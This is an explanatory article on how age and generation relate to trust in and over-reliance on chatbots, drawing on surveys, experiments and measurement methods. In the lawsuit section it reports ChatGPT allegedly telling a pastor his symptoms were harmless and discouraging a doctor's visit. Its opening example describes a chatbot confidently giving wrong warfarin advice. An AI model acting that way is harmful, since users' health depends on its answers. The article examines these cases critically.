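# Age and generational differences in over-reliance on conversational AI

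## What counts as relying too much on a chatbot?

Conversational AI is software that answers in ordinary language, by text or speech. It includes chatbots such as ChatGPT and voice assistants such as Siri. Today's chatbots produce their answers with a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on very large amounts of text. An LLM can produce a false statement in the same fluent, confident prose as a true one, and a person who accepts the false statement has over-relied on the chatbot. Researchers study whether children, younger adults and older people do this at different rates, and why.

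Suppose a 74-year-old woman who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. Her 19-year-old grandson asks the same chatbot the same question. It confidently tells them both yes, which is wrong because ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people on warfarin. The grandmother has a low opinion of chatbots and would say so in a survey, but it is Sunday evening and her knee hurts, so she takes the tablet. The grandson likes chatbots and uses one every day, but he checks the package leaflet and finds the warning. The example would work equally well if their ages were reversed.

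### Trust and reliance

*Trust* is a person's attitude that they can depend on a system, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. *Reliance* is whether the person adopts, checks or rejects an answer. A grandmother may have little trust in a chatbot and still rely on it completely. Raees and Papangelis (2026) make the same distinction in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on AI advice, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier findings that people may accept advice despite reservations about the system that gave it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) write in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that trust influences the intention to rely on a system, but people also rely on it to save time, cut their workload or avoid a risk.

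In a real case, it is easy to confuse relying on a chatbot with trusting it. Yarza Navarro-Schär's *When the Chatbot Becomes the Doctor* describes a Florida pastor's lawsuit against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. According to the complaint, ChatGPT repeatedly classed his symptoms as harmless and discouraged him from seeing a doctor. He stayed at home for weeks while his condition worsened, and in July 2025 he entered intensive care with a severe pulmonary embolism. Yarza Navarro-Schär treats this as "overtrust", meaning trust higher than the system's performance justifies. That may well be right, but the complaint describes his conduct, and it would take separate evidence to show how much he trusted the chatbot and how much he just hoped the symptoms would pass.

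*Over-reliance* means accepting an answer that is wrong, or depending on a system more than its performance justifies. *Under-reliance* means rejecting an answer that is right. *Calibrated reliance* means accepting right answers and rejecting or checking wrong ones, so that dependence matches performance.

The two parts of the definition of over-reliance, accepting wrong answers and trusting a chatbot unreasonably, don't always occur together. If a chatbot gets 99 of 100 trivia questions right, someone who accepts all 100 answers has accepted one falsehood, yet it is hard to call the policy unreasonable. The same policy looks reckless for questions about drug interactions. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that as systems improve, their remaining errors become more convincing and harder to catch. They also distinguish over-reliance, a failure on a particular occasion, from over-dependence, the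 long-term habit of letting a system replace one's own judgement. A student who relies on a chatbot for years can lose skills even if every answer they accept is correct.

*Verification* means checking an answer against another source or person before using it. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each beside a chatbot's answer. Three of the answers were right and three were wrong. Participants could consult anything they liked, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Checking was mostly a personal habit, since 82 participants opened sources other than AI tools for all six questions and 63 did so for none.

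Yazan and colleagues describe some of the constant checkers as under-relying. This doesn't quite fit the definition above, because a person who checks a correct answer and then adopts it has spent some time but has not rejected anything true.

*Anthropomorphism* means attributing human traits, such as a mind or feelings, to something that is not human. It is a belief about what the system is, so it differs from trust and reliance, though it may contribute to both. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that a model's follow-up questions and expressions of empathy affect how competent and trustworthy users think it is. But a person can thank a chatbot warmly and still check every figure it produces.

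### Two error rates

To measure over- and under-reliance, a researcher needs answers already known to be right or wrong, and a record of what people did with them. Then there are two basic rates:

$$\text{over-reliance rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers accepted}}{\text{wrong answers shown}}$$

$$\text{under-reliance rate} = \frac{\text{right answers rejected}}{\text{right answers shown}}$$

In an invented test, a chatbot gives ten answers, seven right and three wrong. Ines accepts five right answers and one wrong one. Paul accepts three right answers and all three wrong ones.

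| | Ines | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Over-reliance rate | 1/3 = 33% | 3/3 = 100% |
| Under-reliance rate | 2/7 = 29% | 4/7 = 57% |
| Answers judged correctly | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Both accepted six answers, so a researcher who counted only acceptances would call them equally reliant. But Paul is far worse calibrated, because he caught none of the errors and rejected more than half of the good answers. Raees and Papangelis criticize two common measures for the same reason. Neither the share of decisions that agree with the AI nor the share that people change after seeing its advice shows whether the agreement was deserved.

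Overall accuracy, in the bottom row of the table, can also mislead, because it depends heavily on how often the chatbot happens to be right. Someone who accepted all ten answers without reading them would have an over-reliance rate of 100% and still judge seven of ten correctly, the same as Ines. Someone who rejected all ten would judge three correctly, the same as Paul. This is why accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones need separate rates.

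Researchers disagree about which cases belong in the denominator. If Paul already believed one of the three falsehoods before the chatbot repeated it, the chatbot may have merely agreed with him, but the simple rate still counts the case as over-reliance. About half of the studies in Raees and Papangelis's review use a stricter approach, which counts only cases where either the person's first answer or the AI's advice was correct, but not both. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to 223 dermatologists who classified images of skin lesions, saw an AI's advice and could then change their answers. The doctors' main problem was under-reliance. When they were wrong at first and the AI was right, they switched in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When they were right and the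 AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 cases (86%).

The stricter method isolates the influence of the advice better, but it requires people to answer before they see the advice, and they often go to a chatbot because they don't have an answer. The simple rate is usually more practical for ordinary chatbot use, as long as readers don't take it as proof that the chatbot caused the belief.

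### Partial acceptance and telling good from bad

Many answers are numbers, and people can move part of the way towards a number. For this researchers use the *weight of advice*, the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the person moves after seeing it:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

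Say someone guesses that two cities are 400 km apart, a chatbot's figure is 600 km, and the person settles on 480. The weight of advice is (480 − 400) / (600 − 400) = 0.4. Zero means the person ignored the advice and 1 means they adopted it outright. (Raees and Papangelis's appendix prints the fraction upside down, which would turn this 0.4 into 2.5.)

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the description of the adviser suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. So most people trust their own estimate more than someone else's, which is often a mistake because the average of two independent, well-meant estimates usually beats either alone. A weight of 0.4 is neither good nor bad in itself.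 If the cities in the example are really 410 km apart, the person's estimate was better before asking.

*Sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", measures how well someone tells good answers from bad ones. It comes from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that began with problems like picking out a faint signal from noise. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to AI advice as follows:

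$$d' = z(\text{share of right answers accepted}) - z(\text{share of wrong answers accepted})$$

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The result, d′, is a distance in standard deviations. As *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains, a d′ of zero means the person cannot tell the two kinds apart, and larger values mean the person can do so more easily.

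The formula fails for Paul because he accepted 100% of the wrong answers, and z of 100% is infinite. A standard correction adds 0.5 to each count of acceptances and 1 to each total. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses it for a different detection task. Paul's shares become 3.5/8 and 3.5/4, giving him a d′ of about −1.3. The negative value means that he accepted wrong answers more readily than right ones. Ines gets about 0.8. These figures are rough because there are so few answers. For example, the same correction gives a person who accepts all ten answers a d′ of nearly 0.4, when it should be zero.

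d′ is useful because it separates discernment from a general readiness to say yes, which Berger and colleagues measure as response bias. In ten datasets with over 41,000 judgements, mostly about specialised classifiers rather than chatbots, people who disagreed with the AI adopted its advice in 34% of cases when it was right and rejected it in 80% of cases when it was wrong. Those pooled shares give a d′ of only about 0.4 and a marked bias towards rejecting advice. Two age groups could have the same over-reliance rate but need different remedies, because one spots errors while the other rejects nearly everything.

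None of these measures fits a long conversation very well. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a user may accept a chatbot's reasons but reject its recommendation, or keep two sentences of a paragraph and rewrite the rest. They also note that early replies can influence later questions. They suggest tracking how much of a text people keep and how their reliance changes from turn to turn. Most of the reliable figures come from factual questions, because personal advice may have no agreed right answer to score against.

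### Attitude, intention and behaviour

Researchers can ask people how much they trust chatbots, ask what they would do with a chatbot's answer, or watch what they do. These methods can give different results that are all accurate. For example, a group of people in their forties might report an average trust of 3 on a scale of 1 to 7. Four in five might say they would check a medical answer, but in an experiment, one in four might actually check.

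The trust question is about chatbots in general, so one respondent may have a homework helper in mind and another a bank's customer-service bot, and a person who has never used either can still answer. When people state an intention, they predict their own behavior at leisure, about something that sounds responsible. They make the observed choice under time pressure, on a particular question, when they can save some effort.

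Trust does matter to behaviour, but it can vanish from a summary. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, a person whose trust was one standard deviation above average had about 1.7 times the odds of answering correctly when the chatbot was right, other things equal, and about 0.7 times the odds when it was wrong. Over all six questions the two effects cancelled out. If a trusting age group and a sceptical one took the same test, they could finish with equal scores, the trusting group having swallowed more falsehoods and the sceptical group having discarded more truths. (The trust questions came after the task, so participants' experience with the chatbot may have coloured their answers.)

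Observed choices are therefore the only direct evidence of over-reliance, but they have weaknesses. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay participants or online crowd workers, often on tasks in which they had nothing at stake. A person who accepts a chatbot's answer about hotel reviews without checking it may be much more careful about their own medicine. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) also notes that a record of outcomes cannot distinguish someone who thought an answer over and agreed from someone who simply complied.

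### Age, cohort and period

Differences in behavior between age groups can have several sources. An age effect is a difference due to how old people are, such as a change in memory or eyesight. A cohort effect is a difference due to when they were born, such as having grown up with or without the internet. A period effect is a difference due to when researchers studied them, such as before or after chatbots became common. A single survey cannot separate age from cohort, since everyone who is 70 in a given year was born at about the same time.

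A *generation* is a named birth cohort: Baby Boomers (born 1946–1964), Generation X (1965–1980), Millennials (1981–1996) and Generation Z (1997–2012). "Older adults" has no fixed starting age. Some researchers start at 60 and others at 65, so two studies of older adults may cover different age ranges.

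## Which age groups use chatbots most, and which say they trust them?

In the United States, adults under 50 use chatbots the most, and adults under 30 are the most likely to expect harm from AI. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports both findings from a survey by the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. Pew surveyed 5,119 members of its standing panel from 17 to 23 February 2026, and the results are representative of all US adults.

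| % of US adults who … | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| use chatbots (2024) | 55 | 41 | 25 | 12 |
| use chatbots (2026) | 66 | 61 | 42 | 23 |
| use them daily | 31 | 34 | 19 | 7 |
| use them for medical advice | 27 | 25 | 17 | 11 |
| use them for emotional support or advice | 20 | 13 | 4 | 2 |
| feel extremely or very confident using them | 31 | 23 | 12 | 6 |
| expect AI to affect society negatively | 48 | 39 | 38 | 35 |
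| expect AI to affect society positively | 14 | 17 | 18 | 15 |
| are not sure how AI will affect society | 8 | 12 | 12 | 21 |

Chatbot use rose at every age between 2024 and 2026, and nearly doubled among people aged 65 and over. Adults in their thirties and forties have roughly caught up with those under 30. The size of the rise is approximate because Pew changed its question. In 2024 it asked people who had heard of chatbots whether they had "ever used" one, while the 2026 figures count people who say they "ever use" them. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up could say yes to the first question and no to the second, so the actual rise may be larger.

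People 65 and over are less negative about AI than people under 30, but no more hopeful. In every age group, about one in six expect AI to have a good effect on society. Uncertainty grows with age. Among people 65 and over, 29% don't know how AI will affect them personally, compared with 12% of those under 30. Many older people have little information to judge by, since only 20% have heard a lot about chatbots, compared with 66% of the younger group.

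Pew asked about the effect of AI over the next 20 years, not about whether a chatbot's answers are accurate. A student may expect AI to ruin the job market and still accept whatever a chatbot tells her about the French Revolution.

### How many people over 50 use AI?

Published figures for Americans over 50 run from about a fifth to about four fifths, mostly because researchers asked about different things.

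| What counted as use | Share of over-50s | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms such as ChatGPT or Copilot | 19% | AARP, September–October 2025 |
| A chatbot, in the past year | about 25% | University of Michigan, February 2025 |
| Generative AI | 30% | AARP, September–October 2025 |
| AI that people speak or type to, ever | 55% | University of Michigan, February 2025 |
| Some form of AI | about 80% | AARP, published January 2026 |

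The two figures from autumn 2025 come from an online survey of 3,838 US adults by AARP, an American membership organisation for people over 50. AARP also reports that the share of over-50s who had used generative AI (systems that produce text or images) rose from 9% in 2023 to 18% in 2024 and 30% in 2025. The highest figure comes from AARP's *Navigating the World of AI* (2026), where the term "some form of AI" was broad enough that one respondent mentioned Netflix recommendations.

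The 55% comes from the University of Michigan's National Poll on Healthy Aging, an online and phone survey of 2,883 adults aged 50 to 97. It includes users of voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri, so a person who asks Alexa for the weather is counted even if they have never read text written by an LLM. Half of the respondents had used a voice assistant in the past year, and a quarter had used a chatbot (Brewer, 2025, *Older Americans are using AI*).

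People can read AI answers without opening a chatbot. Gottfried and colleagues found that 38% of Americans aged 65 and over read the AI summaries at the top of search results, compared with the 23% who use chatbots. Another 14% weren't sure whether they read them. Counts of chatbot users therefore leave out some of the older people who could accept a wrong answer from an LLM.

### Younger people outside the United States

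Gallup and a research group at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. According to Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026), 82% had used AI to look things up, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Daily use was about 20% in the United States, Canada and Britain, around 35% in Japan and Italy, and nearly 40% in Brazil.

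The American figure is well below the 31% of under-30s who told Pew that they use chatbots daily. The two surveys covered different ages and recruited people differently, so the gap doesn't show that daily use among young Americans fell between February and November. For the same reason, a ten-point difference between two age groups probably means little if the figures come from different surveys.

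Opinion also varies by country. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism about AI outweighs concern across 37 countries, although worry is high in Western ones. Among teenagers in Brazil, France and the United States, the Digital Wellness Lab (2026) found that Brazilians were the most optimistic about AI and used it most, while the French were the most sceptical and used it least.

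Use and optimism rise together across these three countries, but not across American age groups. Americans under 30 use chatbots far more than those over 65, yet they expect more harm. An American survey is a poor guide to how young people in Brazil feel about AI, and researchers can't infer from either pattern whether a given teenager believes a given answer.

### Stated trust by age

Surveys that ask directly about trust mostly find that older people trust AI less. *Older Adults' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence as a Source of Advice* (Cerino, Felts and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,008 Americans aged 18 to 96 online and found that average trust fell with age. Of those aged 60 and over, 36% considered AI a valid source of advice, and 35% did not trust it at all to give good advice. Only 28% of this group said they had used AI, so most were rating something they had not knowingly used.

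A Polish survey found a much steeper gradient. *Generative AI use before medical visits* (Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz, 2026) collected 1,044 responses in March and April 2026 and asked people to rate their trust in AI from 1 ("do not trust at all") to 5 ("fully trust"). The averages below cover the 880 respondents who had used AI for a health question.

| Age | Respondents | Average trust (1–5) |
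|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 138 | 4.09 |
| 25–34 | 267 | 4.21 |
| 35–44 | 221 | 2.91 |
| 45–54 | 128 | 2.52 |
| 55–64 | 93 | 2.17 |
| 65+ | 33 | 1.76 |

Wójcik and colleagues recruited almost everyone through Instagram, so the sample is far too young. People aged 65 and over make up 4.6% of it but about 25% of Polish adults. This distorts the sample's average: when the researchers reweighted the responses to match the population, average trust fell from 3.25 to between 2.80 and 2.94.

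Reweighting does not correct the gap between age groups, however, because the gap depends on which people in each group answered. Using Instagram is ordinary at 28, but a 70-year-old who sees an invitation there to a survey about medical chatbots, and accepts it, is unusual. If such people are more at ease with technology than others their age, the true gap could be even wider. But the first author's own account is about AI, and if its young followers are enthusiasts, the true gap could be narrower. Fifteen other accounts, on subjects such as cooking and fitness, also received a request to share the invitation, and nobody knows how many responses came from each. Wójcik and colleagues warn that selection may have changed the size of the relationship between age and trust, and possibly even its direction.

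The drop in trust between people aged 25–34 and those aged 35–44 is also odd. It is 1.3 points, about two standard deviations, and there is no obvious reason for so large a change around age 35. Wójcik and colleagues checked the data for suspicious patterns and kept every response, but without timestamps or IP addresses they could not rule out automated or repeated entries. The survey provides some evidence that younger Poles say they trust AI more, but only weak evidence of the size of the difference.

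### Using a chatbot without trusting it

The same Polish respondents' general trust in AI did not always match their trust in a particular answer or their behaviour. Wójcik and colleagues asked all 1,044 whom they would trust more if a doctor's diagnosis contradicted an earlier suggestion from AI. 94% chose the doctor, 6% were undecided and nobody chose the AI, even in the age groups with average trust above 4. Yet of the 519 people who had consulted AI before a medical visit, 144 (28%) said they had at some point given up a visit because the AI suggested they didn't need one.

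These answers are compatible. In the first question, respondents had a doctor's opinion to compare with the AI's, but a person who stays at home has only the AI's. People can therefore rank doctors far above chatbots and still use a chatbot's answer to decide whether to see a doctor.

Younger people also turn to chatbots without ranking them above people. According to YouthLink Scotland's summary of *Generation Isolation 2025*, a study by the English youth charity OnSide, 39% of young people had turned to chatbots for advice, company or support, but only 6% trusted AI more than a real person. The 6% excludes anyone who trusts a chatbot a good deal but trusts a real person more. Among the Americans over 50 in the National Poll on Healthy Aging who had used AI for health information, 10% thought AI was better than a human for this, and 47% thought humans were better. Those who preferred humans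 may have used AI because it was free and available at any hour.

### The older people who do use chatbots

Average trust among older people combines the views of users and non-users, and only users can over-rely on a chatbot. In the National Poll on Healthy Aging, 54% of people over 50 had some or a lot of trust in information from AI, and 46% had very little or none. But 70% of those who had used AI trusted it, compared with 34% of those who had not, so the scepticism among older Americans comes mainly from non-users.

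One poll cannot show whether trust leads people to try AI or trying it leads them to trust it. Older users also differ from their age group as a whole. According to Brewer, people with better health, more education and higher incomes were more likely to have used voice assistants. AARP found that 42% of employed over-50s had used generative AI, twice the share among those without a job. Some of these advantages may help people catch mistakes. In the Michigan poll, 57% of AI users felt confident that they could identify incorrect information from AI, compared with 41% of non-users, but the poll did not test whether they could.

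Pew's figures look rather different with the non-users taken out. Dividing the share of each age group that uses chatbots in a given way by the share that uses them at all gives these rough estimates:

| % of chatbot users who … | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| use them daily | 47 | 56 | 45 | 30 |
| use them for medical advice | 41 | 41 | 40 | 48 |
| use them for emotional support or advice | 30 | 21 | 10 | 9 |
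| feel extremely or very confident using them | 47 | 38 | 29 | 26 |

Adults under 30 are about two and a half times as likely as those 65 and over to ask a chatbot for medical advice, but this difference disappears among chatbot users. The 48% figure is too rough to show that older users ask *more* often, since rounding could move it by about three points either way, but there is no sign that they ask less. Older people may have more medical questions. The gap in confidence also shrinks, from about five to one among all adults to less than two to one among users. However, young users are still much more likely than older users to seek emotional support from chatbots.

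The Polish survey is the main evidence that non-use does not fully explain older people's low trust. Everyone in its table of averages had used AI for health, but the older users still reported much less trust. The survey had only 33 people aged 65 and over, all of whom volunteered online, so this result may not be typical. Still, it is a reason not to assume that older users trust chatbots as much as younger ones do.

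The mix of users is also changing quickly, which makes trends in trust hard to interpret. Suppose use among over-50s rose from the Michigan poll's 55% to 80%, and the new users had been typical non-users. Even if nobody changed their mind, trust among users would fall from 70% to 59%.

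## Which age groups see chatbots as human-like, and does that raise their trust?

In an experiment, 1,485 Americans aged 18 to 77 saw the same chatbot answers, and the youngest adults trusted the chatbot least and found it the least human-like (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2026, *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*). In surveys, by contrast, older Americans mostly report less trust in AI than younger ones.

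The two results can both be right. Many of the older people in surveys had never used a chatbot and were rating AI in general, while everyone in the experiment had used voice technology and rated a system after reading 20 of its answers. Earlier experiments also had mixed results. In the studies that Cohn and colleagues review, people aged 13 to 24 trusted voice assistants more than people aged 40 to 60 did, but adults with an average age of 72 trusted a virtual clinician more than 18-year-olds did.

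### The experiment

The researchers told online participants that the system could answer questions about work, health and general facts. Each participant saw a ready-made question, such as whether to take the drug Topamax while already taking Tylenol, and clicked "ask". Three dots appeared for a second and a half, as if the system were composing a reply, followed by a scripted answer that involved no LLM. The 20 questions covered cooking, travel, careers, health and medication, and everyone received the same information in reply.

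The presentation varied at random. About half of the participants only read the answers, and the others also heard a synthetic female voice read them aloud. Each answer began with "Here's what I found" for about half of the participants and "Here's what the system found" for the others.

After each answer, participants rated its accuracy on a four-point scale, rated how risky an error would be, and said whether they would check the answer against other sources (no, maybe or yes). At the end, they rated the whole system's trustworthiness on a five-point scale. They also rated it from fake to natural, machine-like to human-like, unconscious to conscious, artificial to real, and incompetent to competent. The researchers added these five ratings to get a human-likeness score of up to 25.

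The responses are older than the publication date suggests. They come from a larger experiment with 2,165 people, which the team first described in 2024. The oldest Generation Z participants were 26, so the researchers must have collected the data around 2023, when chatbots were still new to most people.

### Ratings by generation

The table compares each generation with the average of all four.

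| | Generation Z (18–26) | Millennials (27–42) | Generation X (43–57) | Baby Boomers (58–77) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness (points) | −1.1 | +0.5 | no clear difference | +0.5 |
| Trustworthiness (odds ratio) | 0.64 | no clear difference | 1.24 | no clear difference |
| Accuracy of answers (odds ratio) | 0.76 | 1.38 | 1.20 | 0.80 |

An odds ratio below 1 means that a group tended to give lower ratings than average. For example, if half of all participants gave the system one of the top two ratings for trustworthiness, an odds ratio of 0.64 for Generation Z would mean that about 39% of that group did so, and 1.24 for Generation X would mean about 55%.

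The difference in perceived human-likeness is modest. Generation Z scored 1.6 points below Baby Boomers, and the paper's standard errors imply that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 4 points. A randomly chosen Baby Boomer would therefore score higher than a randomly chosen member of Generation Z only about six times in ten.

The two middle generations gave the highest accuracy ratings, and Baby Boomers were nearly as doubtful as Generation Z. Cohn and colleagues suggest that Generation Z knows more about AI's errors, while Baby Boomers are used to getting information from established institutions such as newspapers. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not measure participants' experience with AI or attitudes to it, so they couldn't test either.

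The generations also differed in ethnicity and gender. Half of the Generation Z participants were Hispanic and 71% were women, compared with 5% and 54% of the Baby Boomers. Cohn and colleagues therefore repeated their analyses with controls for education, race, ethnicity and gender. Generation Z's lower ratings for human-likeness, trustworthiness and accuracy remained, as did the Baby Boomers' lower accuracy ratings, but the Millennials' higher human-likeness ratings did not.

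The controls weakened the results more for the five separate scales that make up the human-likeness score. Without controls, each scale showed some difference by age or generation. With them, the only difference that remained statistically significant was that Generation Z rated the system as less conscious. The other differences kept the same direction, so they may be real but small.

The evidence is even weaker for what the researchers call emotional trust. They asked participants whether the system was unbiased, honest, knowledgeable and acting in the user's best interest, and counted how many of these four statements each participant agreed with. The count rose with age, but by less than a fifth of one statement between a typical 22-year-old and a typical 67-year-old. The four statements also don't measure one thing, since their Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely questionnaire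 items are related, was 0.47, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. No single statement showed an age difference that remained after the controls were applied.

The paper gives the Millennials' average age as 24.7, which is impossible for a group aged 27 to 42. This is probably a typo for 34.7, which would not affect the results, but outsiders can't easily check because the data belong to Google Research and are not freely available. Several authors work at Google, which makes the Gemini chatbot. The results do not obviously favor the company, but an independent team should repeat the experiment.

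### Accuracy ratings when every answer is right

As far as the researchers knew, all 20 answers were accurate. Participants had no wrong answers to accept, so the experiment cannot show which generation over-relies on chatbots. It measured how people rated correct information, and the two generations that gave the lowest ratings were, if anything, too sceptical.

Millennials and Generation X came closest to the truth, since "completely accurate" was the right rating for every answer. But they may just be more generous raters. With no false answers to rate, their ratings don't show whether they can spot errors or would be easily fooled. Nor do the results show whether more cautious raters would be protected from false answers or would just discard good ones.

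Many participants also had no way to judge accuracy, and the scale had no "don't know" option. Someone who had never heard of Topamax still had to pick a rating, so a low rating could mean either "this looks wrong" or "I have no idea".

*Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) appears to describe the same experiment with a slightly different selection of 1,530 people. The main results are the same, which is mildly reassuring about how the team chose its sample. But the phrase "trust calibration" in the title overstates what the experiment could show, because it included no wrong answers.

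### Perceived risk and the intention to check

The generations did not differ in how risky they thought an error would be. Participants who thought an answer was more accurate also rated it less risky. Their opinion of its accuracy should not have affected this rating, because the question was about the consequences if the system got the information wrong. Some of them may have rated how likely an error was instead.

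Overall, age did not affect whether people said they would check an answer, but it did affect which answers they said they would check. The odds ratios below are per standard deviation of age, roughly 17 years in this sample.

| Topic | Odds ratio for intending to check |
|---|---|
| Medication | 1.40 |
| Health | 1.15 |
| Careers | 0.91 |
| Travel | 0.89 |
| Cooking | 0.76 |

Older participants were more inclined than younger ones to check medical answers and less inclined to check answers on other topics. All five differences remained after demographic controls. Cohn and colleagues point out that most people over 60 have at least one health disorder and many take several medicines, so a wrong medical answer could do them more harm. If this explanation is right, older people are sensibly saving their effort for the answers that matter most to them, and an average across topics would hide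 this pattern.

However, these are stated intentions, and the grandmother who takes warfarin might well have clicked "yes" too.

### A voice and the word "I"

Adding a voice raised the human-likeness score by about half a point, or a third of the gap between Generation Z and Baby Boomers. It also made the answers seem slightly more accurate, although the text was identical. Cohn and colleagues found no sign that the voice affected some generations more than others.

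The experiment could still have missed a considerable difference between generations in how the voice affected them. Each generation had fewer than 400 people, half of whom heard the voice, and scores varied widely. As a result, the estimate of the voice's effect within a single generation has a margin of error of nearly a point in either direction, which is larger than the effect itself. The experiment also used only one voice, which sounded like an American woman speaking clearly, and participants of different ages might respond differently to another.

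The choice between "I" and "the system" did not change the human-likeness score in any generation. Participants saw the same opening words 20 times and may have stopped reading them. Real chatbots use "I" throughout a conversation, often with expressions of sympathy, so this was a weak test of human-like wording.

*Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024) did find in its full sample that "I" made answers about medication seem more accurate and less risky, but made answers about careers seem less accurate and riskier. It is hard to see why one pronoun would have opposite effects on the two topics, so these results need replication before anyone designs a chatbot around them.

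### Does seeing a chatbot as human-like raise trust?

People who saw the system as more human-like trusted it more. In the full sample of 2,165, each extra point of human-likeness was associated with about 30% higher odds of a better trustworthiness rating. This is a strong relationship, but part of it comes from how the researchers measured human-likeness. One of the five scales ran from incompetent to competent, and people trust a system more if they consider it competent, whether or not it seems human.

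Trust may also lead people to see a chatbot as human-like. The researchers asked participants to explain whether the system seemed like a real person, and analysed 400 of the replies, half from people with low human-likeness scores and half from people with high ones. Those with high scores were more likely to mention the quality of the answers. One Baby Boomer wrote that the system "answered the question like a real person would". Good answers may therefore lead people to trust a system first and see it as human-like afterwards.

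The voice offers a better test of cause and effect because participants were randomly assigned to hear it. In the full sample, it raised human-likeness and perceived accuracy, but not the overall trustworthiness rating. This counts against a large effect of human-likeness on trust, but doesn't rule out a small one. If the association between human-likeness and trust across individuals were entirely causal, the voice's boost to human-likeness would have raised the odds of a better trustworthiness rating by only about 20%, which even an experiment of this size could miss.

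Differences between generations don't follow the pattern seen among individuals either. Baby Boomers rated chatbots above average for human-likeness but below average for accuracy. Generation X gave unremarkable ratings for human-likeness but above-average ones for trustworthiness. Only Generation Z fits that pattern, with low ratings on every measure.

Whether seeing a chatbot as human-like raises trust may depend on which human traits people attribute to it. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, separate experience, such as emotions and consciousness, from intelligence, such as reasoning and planning. According to *The Embodied Hijack*, a paper about why people respond to AI as they would to a person, beliefs about an LLM's mental states predicted trust in its advice differently from judgements of its intelligence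 alone. Cohn and colleagues' score adds the two together. Generation Z's score was low, but after demographic controls only its rating for consciousness was still lower. Young adults who are sure that a chatbot feels nothing could still follow its advice because they think it is very intelligent.

### A companion for older people in Singapore

Seeming human may even put some older people off companion chatbots. A team at the Singapore University of Technology and Design invited 140 people aged 60 to 89 to talk to Ami Chat, a social chatbot it had built with an LLM. Ami Chat talks aloud with users and appears on screen as a cartoon of a warm-hearted Singaporean woman who replies in short, colloquial phrases. Afterwards, participants answered questions about their attitudes and whether they intended to use a social chatbot in daily life.

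*Factors influencing older adults' intention to use social chatbots* appeared in the journal *Innovation in Aging*. According to Asia Research News' *Chatbot companions win over older adults by being genuine rather than 'human'*, participants were keener to use the chatbot if they felt confident operating it, it seemed genuine and responsive, and talking to it felt like talking to a friend. Practical and health-related factors explained 26% of the variation in people's intentions to use it, and the chatbot's social qualities explained another 27%.

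People who rated their health as worse were also more willing to use chatbots, especially those who had difficulty concentrating or were less satisfied with life. Difficulty concentrating could make it harder to notice a chatbot's mistakes, so the most willing users may not be the best at catching them. The study did not test this.

Asian Scientist's *Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don’t Pretend To Be Human* (2026) reports that participants who saw Ami Chat as more human-like were less inclined to use it, but it omits an important condition. Asia Research News explains that this negative relationship appeared once the researchers had accounted for how close the conversation felt. If two women both felt they had been chatting with a friend, the one who thought Ami Chat more human would tend to be less keen to use it. But a chatbot that seems more human may also feel more like a friend,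 and this comparison leaves out that benefit.

In a smaller study of the same chatbot, *Older Adults’ Attitude Towards and Intent to Use of AI-Powered Conversational Agents* (Sou, Lau and colleagues, 2025), 32 people aged 66 to 85 talked to Ami Chat for about 20 minutes. Feeling closer to the chatbot predicted a stronger intention to use it (a coefficient of 1.30), while seeing it as more human-like predicted a weaker one (−0.65). If these are standardised coefficients from a single model, someone one standard deviation above average on both closeness and human-likeness would have an intention 0.65 standard deviations above average. A standardised coefficient above 1 also suggests that the predictors overlap heavily, which makes the separate estimates unstable, particularly with only 32 people.

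Everyone in each study also used the same chatbot, so the researchers compared people who perceived it differently without testing more or less human-like versions. Rüth and Eifler (2026) tested such versions in *Why should I use social chatbots?*, and potential users were slightly more willing to use the more human-like ones. The Singapore results are therefore weak evidence that a less human-like companion would attract more older people.

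The two Singapore studies also provide little evidence about age differences, because neither included younger adults, who might react to Ami Chat in the same way. Participants said they were willing to keep talking to a chatbot after one short session, but this doesn't show that they would believe what it told them about their medicines.

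## Does age predict who follows a chatbot's advice, including wrong advice?

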